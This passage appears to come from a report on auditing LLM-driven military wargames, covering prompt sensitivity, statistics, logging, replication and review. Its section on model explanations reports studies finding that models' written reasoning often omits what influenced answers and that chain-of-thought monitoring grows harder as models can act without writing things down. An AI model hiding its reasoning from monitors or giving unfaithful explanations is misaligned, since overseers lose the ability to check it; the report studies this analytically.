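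In October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported results for the same game, with matched random seeds and a correction for the number of comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points cooperation shifted when two copies of a model played each other. The October figures are the largest gap between any two versions.

| Model | Persona layout, May | Persona layout, October | Description of the game, October | Layout of past moves, October |
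|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 | 36.0 | 9.0* | 13.8* |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0* |

*Not statistically significant.

A team that had tested only DeepSeek in May would have concluded that persona layout hardly matters. The test software may also have contributed to the shifts, because it recorded any answer it still could not read after one retry as a defection. A layout that produced more unreadable answers would therefore have looked less cooperative.

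Prompt format usually affected cooperation more when the opponent was another model than when it was a simple fixed strategy, such as always cooperating. Switching from prose to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against fixed strategies, compared with 75 against a copy of itself. Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek was less sensitive to format against another model. A staff that tests Red only against a scripted Blue could therefore badly underestimate how much wording matters when models play both sides.

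### A simulated social network

The second experiment mostly tested design choices. A hundred simulated users with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted, reposted and replied for 15 rounds. In the May study, Ye and colleagues started GPT-5.2 on networks that linked slightly more like-minded users, and the share of interactions within the same camp rose from 46 to 54 percent. Changing which camp held the best-connected positions moved the share between 69 and 76 percent, so it affected how strong the echo chamber was but not whether one formed. Showing users ten posts instead of five made the echo chamber a little stronger. Changing how often users were active, or how many rounds they remembered, made no significant difference.

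By October, two of these results for GPT-5.2 had swapped, so that user activity had a significant effect and the number of posts no longer did. A test that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none, and even robustness checks may need repeating.

The October study also rewrote the users' personas from bullets to prose. GPT-5.2 picked the same type of action 99.7 percent of the time, but the same target only 55.1 percent. In a wargame, the equivalent would be a Red that protests and patrols as often as before but targets Estonia instead of Norway. An analyst who counted only types of action would miss the change.

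### Three levels and an audit card

Ye and colleagues turn these lessons into a checklist called TRAILS, which sorts design choices into three levels:

- The agent level covers the model, its persona, its beliefs and its memory. In a wargame, this is mostly Red.
- The interaction level covers who acts when, what they can see and do, and how organisers intervene. Menus, turn order and injects belong here.
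- The system level covers the surrounding structure and population, such as the alliances in a scenario and the number of countries.

Changes of wording form a separate list, which includes layout, the order of instructions, labels and the format of the game's history.

An accompanying audit card has five steps. The researcher states the claim, lists the changes to test and says which should matter, fixes the alternatives and the standard for success before seeing results, reports the size and uncertainty of each effect, and limits the conclusion to what the results support. The verdict is "robust", "scope-limited", "implementation-sensitive" or "inconclusive". By this standard, the claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates is implementation-sensitive because it depends on a layout that should be irrelevant. The claim that echo chambers form is scope-limited because it holds only for some starting networks,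 and real networks also differ from one another.

### How far this applies to crisis games

Neither experiment closely resembles a crisis, and Ye and colleagues exclude simulations whose agents are states. A wargame persona usually sits inside a long briefing, which might weaken the effect of the persona's layout. A 76-point shift therefore might not appear in a game about Taiwan.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth had five models give free-text advice in a version of the Taiwan game that Lamparth had used with experts. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could change the advice more than random variation did. These models are now old, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

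Touchent found by accident that a single instruction changed how often a model launched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs when an English prompt told it to write all its analysis in English, but in only 40 percent when the same prompt left out that instruction. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every scenario and language. That stability offers little reassurance, because a model that nearly always launches has little room to vary.

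Repeating a question can also change the answer. Jensen and colleagues put each escalation question to each model five times, shuffling the options, and all five answers matched on only 43 percent of the prompts. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek V3.2 was the least consistent model, with all five answers matching on 25 percent of prompts, although it was the steadiest when Ye and colleagues changed the persona's layout. The tests differ, but they suggest that a staff cannot assume a model that is steady in one setting will be steady in another.

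Turning down the model's randomness would make repeat runs agree more closely, but the finding would still depend on an arbitrary software setting. In Elbaum and Panter's crisis game, the lowest setting narrowed the range of escalation scores from roughly 1–12 to 1–5, but it also nearly halved the average. Nobody knows which setting is closer to a real government.

### The butcher's thumb

Suppose a staff runs a game 1,000 times with one model, and Red backs down in 62 percent of the runs. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

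1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000) ≈ 0.03

or 3 points either way. A slide could correctly report "62 percent, plus or minus 3" and still mislead everyone in the room, because the margin covers only the luck of the draw within that one set-up.

League and Dawson compare repeated runs of a biased simulation to weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale. A hundred weighings give a precise answer that is a few ounces too heavy. Raising the number of runs to 10,000 would cut the margin of error to about 1 point but would not reduce the bias.

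Using several models gives a rough idea of how heavy the thumb might be. Suppose the staff splits the same 1,000 runs among five models. The average is still 62 percent, but the models' individual rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. With only five models, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78, and the margin becomes

2.78 × 15 / √5 ≈ 19 points

The range is now 43 to 81 percent, about six times as wide for the same number of runs. Even this is optimistic, because it treats the five models as a random sample of all the models the staff might have used. It also covers only what models do on average, and the real adversary could fall well outside it.

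In real data from Jensen and colleagues, eight models chose a nuclear option 14.4 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points between models. The same calculation gives a margin of about 4.4 points for the average. Each model gave nearly 30,000 answers to escalation questions, so an analyst who used one model and treated every answer as independent would have reported a margin of about 0.4 points. A ninth model could plausibly choose a nuclear option anywhere from 1 to 27 percent of the time.

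Testing more models does not help if they all share the same bias. If training text does favour escalation, as Panda and Reddie argue, models from five developers might agree closely and all be too aggressive. Only a comparison with outside evidence, such as games with human players or sealed forecasts, could reveal this, and there is very little such evidence for nuclear war.

### When a ranking is safer than a number

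Commanders often need to know only which of two options is better, and Chupilkin's attack-or-wait game shows why this may be easier to establish than an exact probability. Besides the known deadline, Chupilkin tested adding a third country and letting two countries exchange public messages. Each figure below is the percentage of 20 games that ended in war, calculated from the published rates and differences.

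| Model | Two countries | Three countries | Two countries with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 30 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 65 | 81 | 42.5 |

In Chupilkin's simulations, the rate of war between two countries ranged from 0 to 95 percent depending on the model. The average was 65 percent, but a margin of error based on the spread between models would be about 70 points either way, so reporting "a 65 percent chance of war" would be close to meaningless. The direction of the effects was more consistent. Adding a third country made war more common in all four models, and adding messages made it less common in every model that produced wars without them. Chupilkin also recalculated the averages with each model left out in turn. The two-country rate varied from 55 to 87 percent, but the ranking of the conditions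 by how often war occurred never changed.

A recommendation to keep a channel open between the two sides would therefore be fairly robust within this game. But some differences are small. With 20 games per cell, GPT-5's increase from 95 to 100 percent comes from a single game. A ranking of options can also be wrong if a bias affects some of them more than others.

### A minimum test plan

Planners might ask whether Red is less likely to use force if Blue opens with talks instead of a blockade. A reasonable minimum test would be to run both openings in a standard set-up on five models, then repeat the comparison, changing one thing at a time.

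| What changes | Kind of change | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of Red's persona | Wording | Prose, bullet list, table |
| Description of the crisis | Wording | Two neutral paraphrases |
| Model | Design | Five, from at least three developers |
| Red's memory | Design | Full record, last two turns |
| Order of play | Design | Blue first, both at once |
| Adjudicator | Design | Two different models |

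If the game uses a menu, the software should also reshuffle the options on every run, which costs nothing extra.

Before the first run, the staff writes down the finding it wants to test and the smallest difference that would affect the decision, such as 10 points. It also records every version in the table, which changes ought to matter, and how it will score refusals and unreadable answers. Someone outside the team keeps a dated copy. League and Dawson want studies to use a fixed model version, preferably stored locally, because if the supplier updated the model partway through, the result would mix two models. But locally stored models may not be the ones that decision-makers use.

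The number of runs required depends on how small a difference the staff needs to detect. If each game has a yes-or-no outcome and the rates are near 50 percent, 30 runs per opening give an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of about 35 percentage points. Detecting a 20-point gap with the same probability takes about 100 runs per opening, and a 10-point gap takes nearly 400. Payne's 21 nuclear games were far too few for comparisons like these.

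The plan tests seven set-ups with two openings on five models, which takes 7,000 runs at 100 runs per opening. That is enough to find large gaps within each model, but answering the 10-point question requires combining results across the models. The plan avoids the 48,000 runs needed to test every combination of the changes, but it may miss changes that matter only in combination.

The computing is probably manageable, but having officers check every ruling is not. If each run had six rulings and officers spent 75 seconds on each, roughly as they did at the staff college, checking them all would take 875 hours. The staff will have to check a sample. A game without officers' corrections is also a different game from the one the staff may have shown the commander.

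**When a finding reverses**, the report should say so next to the finding, with the size of the change. The right response depends on what caused the reversal:

- If talks stop working when Red remembers a broken ceasefire, the staff should add that condition to the finding and ask intelligence officers what the real leadership remembers.
- If talks stop working when the persona is in a table, the staff should withdraw the finding.
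- If one model of the five disagrees, the staff should name it and read its games. It should not drop the model or let the other four outvote it, because the odd one out may be the only one without a thumb on the scale.

### Whether any finding could pass

One objection is that every finding will fail under some variation if enough are tried. Some of these failures would happen by chance. If a staff runs 20 tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Chupilkin adds that nobody can sample fairly from all possible prompts, and that a small rewording may change the meaning of the experiment. On this view, a finding needs to be stable only across meaningful variations.

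Given this objection, staff cannot require that results never change, but they should still test a few rewordings that any reader would call equivalent. The Prisoner's Dilemma results show how much such rewordings can matter. Chupilkin's checks compared models but did not vary the wording, so staff should test reworded prompts before relying on the ranking. Setting a tolerance in advance and correcting for the number of tests prevents most false alarms.

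Ye and colleagues answer the related complaint about cost by setting the level of auditing according to the kind of claim. An exploratory claim, such as "this plan may have a fuel problem", needs only enough checking to show that it did not come from a single prompt, seed or model. A claim about a mechanism, such as "Red backs down because it fears losing its ally", needs tests of other possible causes of the same behaviour. Claims that guide policy, which would include a choice between war plans, need the strongest audit. Ye and colleagues accept that even a claim that passes its audit remains weaker than evidence from people.

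In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated how AI companies, regulators and funders respond to published test scores. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions. Because they had few runs with language models, they based their statistical claims on a version in which the actors followed fixed rules. They used the language-model runs mainly to read the actors' reasoning and to check whether the results went in the same direction as those from the rule-based version.

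A military staff could divide the work similarly, using a rule-based combat model to produce numbers and the language model to generate questions. If the staff can do only 200 runs on one model, it can still give the commander a useful list of questions but should leave out the percentages.

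## Records, model explanations and independent review

Reviewers can trace a simulated nuclear exchange, or count the rulings behind a finding, only if someone kept the records. Without an archive to check, Adl and Williams could not have worked out that placeholder software had probably played about a third of their Greenland games.

To audit a game, a reviewer must be able to see what happened, rerun it, and challenge it by changing whatever looks doubtful and checking whether the result holds. A team can offer one of these abilities without the others. For example, a reviewer with a complete transcript can read every move, but can't rerun the game if the model no longer exists.

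### What the log has to contain

| Ability | Contents of the log |
|---|---|
| Seeing what happened | Every prompt exactly as the model received it, the source documents, every move, ruling, die roll and refusal, and the text before and after each human edit |
| Rerunning it | The exact model version, its settings, the random seeds, the harness code, and a saved copy of the game after every turn |
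| Challenging it | The reasons for human edits, every discarded run and why the team discarded it, and a path from each figure in a briefing back to the runs behind it |

This is more than the Pentagon's minimum record requires, and Epstein's adjudication statement covers only the judge.

Discarded runs are easy to leave out of the record, and leaving them out can make a plan look much better than it is. Suppose a plan wins half its games on average. The chance that it wins at least 8 games out of 10 is about 5 percent. If the team plays ten batches of ten and briefs only the best batch, the chance that this batch has at least 8 wins is 43 percent. The log of that batch would be accurate, and a reviewer who saw nothing else would find no fault in it. The harness should therefore save every run automatically, in a place where the team can't delete anything.

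The steps from log to briefing matter because language models now help write the briefings too. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that a source who had seen a demonstration of Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, told the BBC that officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. If a model condenses 300 runs into one page, the log should also include its prompt and drafts.

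Officers may not have the tools to collect all this. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one US official complained that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, had no API, which would let other software send prompts and collect answers. Without one, an officer has to paste in each prompt and copy out each answer by hand, which is manageable for five runs but impractical for five hundred.

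### Rerunning a game on a hosted model

Staff usually can't rerun a game exactly with a hosted model, which runs on its supplier's computers. The supplier may have replaced the version they used, and even the same version varies from run to run. Turning off the model's randomness helps but doesn't guarantee a match. Servers process many customers' requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. One different word early in the game can then alter the rest of it.

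The easiest substitute for running the model again is to replay its stored outputs. The harness reads the saved answers, and the reviewer checks that the same moves produce the same losses, scores and slide. This catches errors in the software and the arithmetic but provides no new information about the model.

Statistical replication checks whether separate sets of games produce about the same overall rate, even though individual games differ. If Red backed down in 60 of 100 runs, a second set of 100 could differ by 14 percentage points through chance alone. With 1,000 runs in each set, that margin falls to about 4 points. A gap larger than these margins suggests that something changed, quite possibly the supplier's model. A small gap between two sets of 100 is only weak evidence that nothing changed, because a real shift of 10 points would often go unnoticed.

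Rerunning a simulation as exactly as possible requires an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so a staff can keep its own copy. With the same hardware, software and random seeds, a rerun can match the original word for word, or very nearly.

The most capable models are generally available only as hosted services, so freezing a model usually means accepting a weaker one. This is a serious drawback for an adjudicator, because weaker models tend to lose track of rules and long records. The drawback is less clear for Red, since the weakest model that Lamparth and colleagues tested matched the human experts on more actions than the other models did. A frozen model also becomes out of date, though staff can supply recent facts as source documents.

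For most studies it makes sense to run the main comparison on a frozen model and repeat it on a stronger hosted one. If the results agree, the staff has a finding that a reviewer can reproduce, and some evidence that the frozen model's weaknesses didn't cause it. If they disagree, the staff should report both results and investigate the games where the two models behaved differently.

Owning a copy of a model doesn't guarantee permission to use it. *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) reports new US federal restrictions on DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. An American staff that had built its study on a frozen copy of a DeepSeek model might have to stop using it.

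### Whether a model's stated reasons explain its moves

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they choose a move. It is the most readable part of a log, and an analyst can easily take it as an account of why Red attacked. Researchers distinguish plausible explanations, which sound reasonable to people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its decision. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that a prompt's framing can change what models write about their own state, such as whether they are uncertain, even when that state stays the same. A confidence figure that Red writes, such as "we are 80 percent confident," is not a measurement.

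In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 percent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Both models are now old. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied in July 2026 that a hint can shape a model's written steps even if the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Their reply makes the models look less deceptive, but an analyst reading those explanations still wouldn't have learned about the hint.

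The outlook for monitoring models through their written reasoning has worsened during 2026. In March, OpenAI found this reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way, because they can do more without writing it down and have more control over what they write. The paper describes its two measures as imperfect proxies. At the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

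These studies are about catching AI agents that misbehave, not about wargames, but they still mean that a staff can't reuse last year's evidence that a model's reasoning was trustworthy. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. If developers published these indicators, a staff could at least cite them.

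The log may not contain the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed suppliers' documentation in May, found that OpenAI returned summaries instead of the full text and that several Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. The log should record which version the staff received, because a summary may leave out an important step.

Changing an input gives better evidence of what influenced a model's decision than reading the model's explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out the basic test. The researcher changes one thing in the prompt, then checks whether the decision changed and whether the new explanation mentions the changed input. The explanation counts as faithful if both happened or neither did.

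Suppose Red withdraws its ships and writes that it fears losing its ally. The auditor replays the game from the saved turn 100 times unchanged and 100 times with one sentence altered so that the ally promises support whatever Red does. If Red withdraws in 70 of the unchanged runs but only 25 of the altered ones, the ally's support affected the decision. If the number falls only to 68, the stated reason probably had little effect.

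Red may also have had two reasons to withdraw, either of which was enough. If it was also short of fuel, it would still withdraw after the fear about its ally was removed, even if that fear was real. So the auditor should change the fuel supply separately, then change the fuel supply and the fear together. The auditor should also change something the explanation never mentions, such as the order of the options. If withdrawals then drop, the explanation has left out a cause.

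*RFEval* (2026) instead gives the model altered reasoning and checks whether its later reasoning or its answer changes. This test would suit Payne's simulated nuclear crises, where the models wrote a forecast before each choice. On the turn traced earlier, an auditor could replace GPT-5.2's forecast that Gemini would widen its nuclear use with a forecast that Gemini would keep to conventional weapons. If GPT-5.2 launched just as often with the altered forecast, the original forecast would be a poor explanation of the launch.

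*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines an easier check, which is to ask the model for the smallest edit to the prompt that would change its answer, then make that edit and see whether the answer changes. If a model can't predict this, its other explanations are weak evidence of why it acted as it did.

All these tests show what influences the model, but a real leader may respond to different things. The model's explanations don't reliably show how a leader would reason either, because all six models that Solopova and colleagues tested gave mostly cooperative reasons and few adversarial ones. An analyst can use the explanations to decide which inputs to change, but shouldn't quote them in a briefing as the adversary's thinking.

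### When a supplier's model is withdrawn

On 27 February 2026, President Trump directed US agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and gave his department six months to remove its models. Anthropic had asked for two exceptions to military use, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* notes that the department had reportedly used Claude for operational planning as well as intelligence. In March, CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* described Claude as the only large-scale AI system then operating on the department's classified systems.

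Replacing Claude took longer than planned. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that it would take more than a month just to begin the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier. On 5 October, more than five weeks after the deadline, the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But the BBC's sources said that the department was still using Claude the week before, and several described the model as embedded in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement that Maven had already switched.

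MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that a California judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, but that an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so. For now, the Pentagon can continue to exclude the models. Asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael answered "Not for sort of war activities", in an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer leaves open whether some other use continues.

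None of these accounts mentions a wargame that lost its model. If one did, its safety case would survive only in part:

| Part of the case | After the model is gone |
|---|---|
| Intended use and harm grade | Both still apply |
| Adversary model | The staff repeats the tests, but can reuse the choices that human teams made |
| Adjudicator | The noise floor no longer applies, but reviewers' own odds on sampled moves do |
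| Escalation | The review of rules and menus still holds, and the control scenarios need new runs |
| Robustness | Results from the other models remain valid |
| Records | A reviewer can still read them, if the staff stored them outside the supplier's system |

If the model that played Red, the simulated adversary, is no longer available, nobody can rerun the simulation behind a finding already delivered to a commander, and any follow-up question would go to a different model. This doesn't make the finding false, but the staff should tell the commander about both limits.

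An update causes the same problem but is harder to notice. While both versions are available, the staff can run each from the same saved positions and compare the results to see how much of the old evidence still applies. A sudden withdrawal may leave no time for this. According to Harris and Cho, the US reportedly put export controls on two Anthropic models on 12 June and lifted them 18 days later. A British or NATO staff using either model could have lost access to it during a study.

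Michael has called relying on one model a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. A staff that tested its finding on five models from the start, as a robustness plan would require, already has replacements and some evidence to support using them.

The case can also make the dependence explicit. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* describes a modular approach in which a manufacturer builds its case on its suppliers' cases, and each assumption in one has to match a guarantee in another. An assumption that no component can guarantee becomes a restriction on use. For example, if a machine detects workers with an infrared camera, the operator may have to limit what the workers wear. A wargame staff might assume that its model will stay the same for 90 days and will not refuse to play an attack. A supplier could write the first assumption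 into a contract and test the second. No supplier can guarantee that a model understands a foreign leader, so a staff that assumes this has to narrow the intended use.

The appeals court counted Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates as a risk, although the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

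### Who should review the case

Normally the organisation that builds a system prepares its assurance case and reviews it first, and a separate authority then decides whether to accept it. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the people who write these cases assume that the authority's reviewers know the system as well as they do. The reviewers then have to search the documents for the argument, and some check the presentation instead. For one air traffic control system, the documents ran to over 500 pages, with nearly 400 supporting files.

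Every possible reviewer of a wargame has a weakness. The builder knows the harness best but has the most to lose from a critical review. The sponsor knows what decision is coming but may want a particular answer, as the Japanese navy's officials did before Midway. A separate test office such as DOT&E is independent of both but is more used to testing physical weapons than simulated political leaders. Outside experts with clearances may know the adversary far better than anyone on the team, but they depend on the sponsor for access and perhaps for their next contract.

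Dividing the work would help. The builder could check that the log is complete, the test office could rerun a sample, and the outside experts could propose defeaters and choose which inputs to change. The sponsor would only confirm that the stated use matches the real decision.

Reviewers will disagree, so each should write down a verdict and a main doubt before they talk. They can settle some factual disagreements by checking the log, such as whether the test rulings included large missile salvos. They should report disagreements about how a foreign leadership thinks to the decision-maker as open defeaters, because no log can resolve them. If they negotiate a shared rating of "moderate confidence" instead, the decision-maker won't learn about the disagreement, which is the most useful thing the reviewers found.

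### Language models as reviewers

Language models could speed up the reading. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into prompts and had four models review assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found real problems but also invented some, and often gave advice too general to use. All four models are old, so today's would probably do better, but the experiment did not test whether a model can spot a bad assumption about Russia.

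Models can also write the safety case under review. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compares cases written by GPT-4o with human-written ones and concludes that the model captured content more reliably than structure. The links in GPT-4o's cases matched those in the human cases with a score of 0.18 in one dataset and 0.50 in the other, where 1 is a perfect match. These links connect evidence to claims, so errors in them are serious.

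The finding about content is weaker. GPT-4o's cases matched 75 to 99 percent of the human elements, but the published formula sets no minimum similarity for a match, and the text's average similarity was only 0.04 to 0.11. The match rate may mostly reflect how many elements the model wrote.

Ikhwantri and Marijan also trained software to tell machine-written cases from human ones. It scored about 0.94 on F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms. A program that always answered "machine" could score about 0.90, because the collection held 217 machine-written cases and 46 human ones.

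Reading a model's reasoning can make an automated reviewer miss more violations. In a simulated security test that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 percent of the violations in logs from a related model, GPT-6 Astra. When it also received the full written reasoning, it missed 51 percent. Exame notes that OpenAI gave neither the number of logs nor a reason for the decline, and that reading the reasoning has helped in other tests. Models from one family may share blind spots, so a staff's reviewer and its Red should at least come from different developers. A model can check that every figure has a source and every defeater has an answer, but a person should decide whether the answers are good enough.

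### Whether classified games can have independent reviewers

Secrecy seems to rule out truly independent review. Only people with clearances can see the plan, the scenario and the intelligence used to model Red, the simulated adversary. The institution that wants the result controls who has access, and nobody can publish a criticism. The supplier also keeps some information commercially confidential, so even a cleared reviewer may learn little about how the developer trained the model.

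Existing arrangements partly address this. The Defense Intelligence Agency validates how foreign forces are represented in games run by the armed services, and British safety cases require independent assurance. These reviewers can work with secret material and are independent of the team, but not of the government whose plan is being tested.

AI companies have begun trying something similar for commercial secrets. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts weaken its conclusions. It can't publish what employees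 say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they will not get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

A defence staff could adopt the rule about cuts almost unchanged. The reviewer's report would include a page stating what the staff withheld and which premises the reviewer therefore could not check. The commander would receive that page with the result.

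Much of the testing doesn't require classified information. A staff could build an unclassified version of its game, with the same harness, models and rules but invented countries and weapons, and give it to university researchers who have no clearance and no contract to protect. The researchers could measure the noise floor, reorder the moves, rewrite the persona as a table and look for rules that reward escalation. Cleared reviewers would still have to judge the real persona and the missile data.

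## When results may inform doctrine, plans or a live crisis

Even after a simulation passes independent review, a commander still doesn't know how much weight to give its results. Approving it "to inform planning" doesn't specify this, because "inform" could mean anything from prompting a phone call to determining where a fleet goes.

### Four degrees of influence

Suppose a staff simulates a blockade of a strait. The result could influence the staff's work to four different degrees.

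| Degree | Example | What would be different without the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a question | Does anyone recheck a lane after clearing it of mines? | Nobody might have asked |
| Adding an option | Ask a neutral country to escort the tankers | The staff would consider one option fewer |
| Shifting a ranking | Delayed escort moves above immediate escort | The staff would recommend something else |
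| Settling a choice | The commander delays the escort because Blue lost fewer ships that way | The commander might decide the opposite |

Staff can use a simulation to raise a question or add an option without trusting it much, because they still have to investigate. Using it to change how options are ranked or to choose between them is safe only if the simulation is right about the factors on which the options differ.

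Using a result to rule out an option deserves as much caution as using it to settle a choice, because staffs rarely look again at an option they have discarded. Adding an option also takes time away from others. If a staff has one free afternoon and uses it to examine the model's suggestion, it can't use that afternoon to examine something else.

### Proud Prophet and Millennium Challenge

In June 1983 the Pentagon began playing Proud Prophet, a secret game about a war between NATO and the Soviet Union. According to War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, several hundred people took part, and the NATO side used NATO's real doctrine and a realistic version of the US nuclear war plan. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made that side's most important decisions through stand-ins. When Soviet forces began to break through,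 NATO fired low-yield nuclear shells. The Soviet side replied in kind, and both sides kept escalating. The NATO side followed its doctrine to a general nuclear strike, and half a billion people died in the simulated war.

Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, says that Weinberger and Vessey then threw out several strategic concepts, including early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning (firing as soon as an attack is detected). Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, credits the game with helping to shift US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. These effects are hard to verify because the Pentagon redacted the findings from the official report, and the fuller accounts rely heavily on Bracken and on Phillip Karber, who helped create the game.

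Proud Prophet produced two lessons, one much better supported than the other. Blue's players learned that their own doctrine led step by step to all-out war, which the staff could confirm by reading the doctrine. They also concluded that Moscow would answer a limited nuclear strike with massive retaliation instead of accepting a ceasefire. This second lesson came from a single game in which Americans played the Soviet side, using Soviet plans as American experts understood them, and their portrayal had not been tested.

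The game was persuasive partly because Weinberger had played it and ordered the final strike himself. A commander who reads that a language model started a nuclear war in 12 of 50 runs hasn't had that experience, and should probably be harder to persuade.

Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million exercise, lost authority because its controllers overrode its results. US Joint Forces Command was using it to assess a new concept, "rapid decisive operations". Marine Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper commanded Red, whose missiles sank or disabled a large part of Blue's fleet. According to Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience had assessed the damage, but the controllers recorded only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. They chose these losses so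 that Blue would have enough ships to continue.

A fault in the simulation prevented Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The naval officer removed every hit from those missiles and found that Blue would have lost only one fewer ship. The controllers set the result aside even though this check had ruled out the most obvious defeater.

Bringing ships back is reasonable if the aim is to practise the next part of an operation, but misleading if analysts then treat that part as evidence that the concept works. Some of the exercise's documents gave its aim as assessing the concept, and others as demonstrating it. The analysis plan defined success so broadly that either validating or revising the concept would count. On 29 July, the exercise director also began giving orders to Red's forces, bypassing Van Riper. That day's rules for night play let Blue, but not Red,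 start fights.

Van Riper had a stake in Red's success, so the report is one side's account. It is still a good model for recording defeaters, because it rates how much each problem damaged the assessment. It treats the one-sided simulated news coverage as a minor problem, but says Blue's success against ballistic missiles supported "absolutely no conclusions", partly because Blue had fired 67 more interceptors than it would really have had. These ratings let a reader discard the bad results and keep the rest. Few people could read them at first, because the request to declassify the document took eleven years and a review by five agencies, according to National Security Archive (2024).

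### Acceptance criteria for three uses

Existing rules don't specify how good a simulation must be before its results can inform doctrine, plans or decisions in a live crisis. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover systems that present commanders with ranked courses of action. Instruction 5000.61 covers simulations, but it leaves the thresholds to whoever accredits each simulation.

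The table's second column gives the requirements that DoD already sets in that instruction. The last three columns contain proposals that no authority has adopted. Deliberate planning means preparing in peacetime for a possible operation.

| Part of the case | Existing US rule, for any use | Doctrine (proposed) | Deliberate planning (proposed) | Live crisis (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary evidence | The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on representations of foreign forces | Human teams play the same game and reach the same finding | Matched human games, plus results against every rival Red | The output does not depend on what Red intends |
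| Rulings | Validation for the stated use, with no threshold | People rejudge every ruling behind the finding | The noise floor is well below the gap between plans, and people check a sample | No rulings by a language model |
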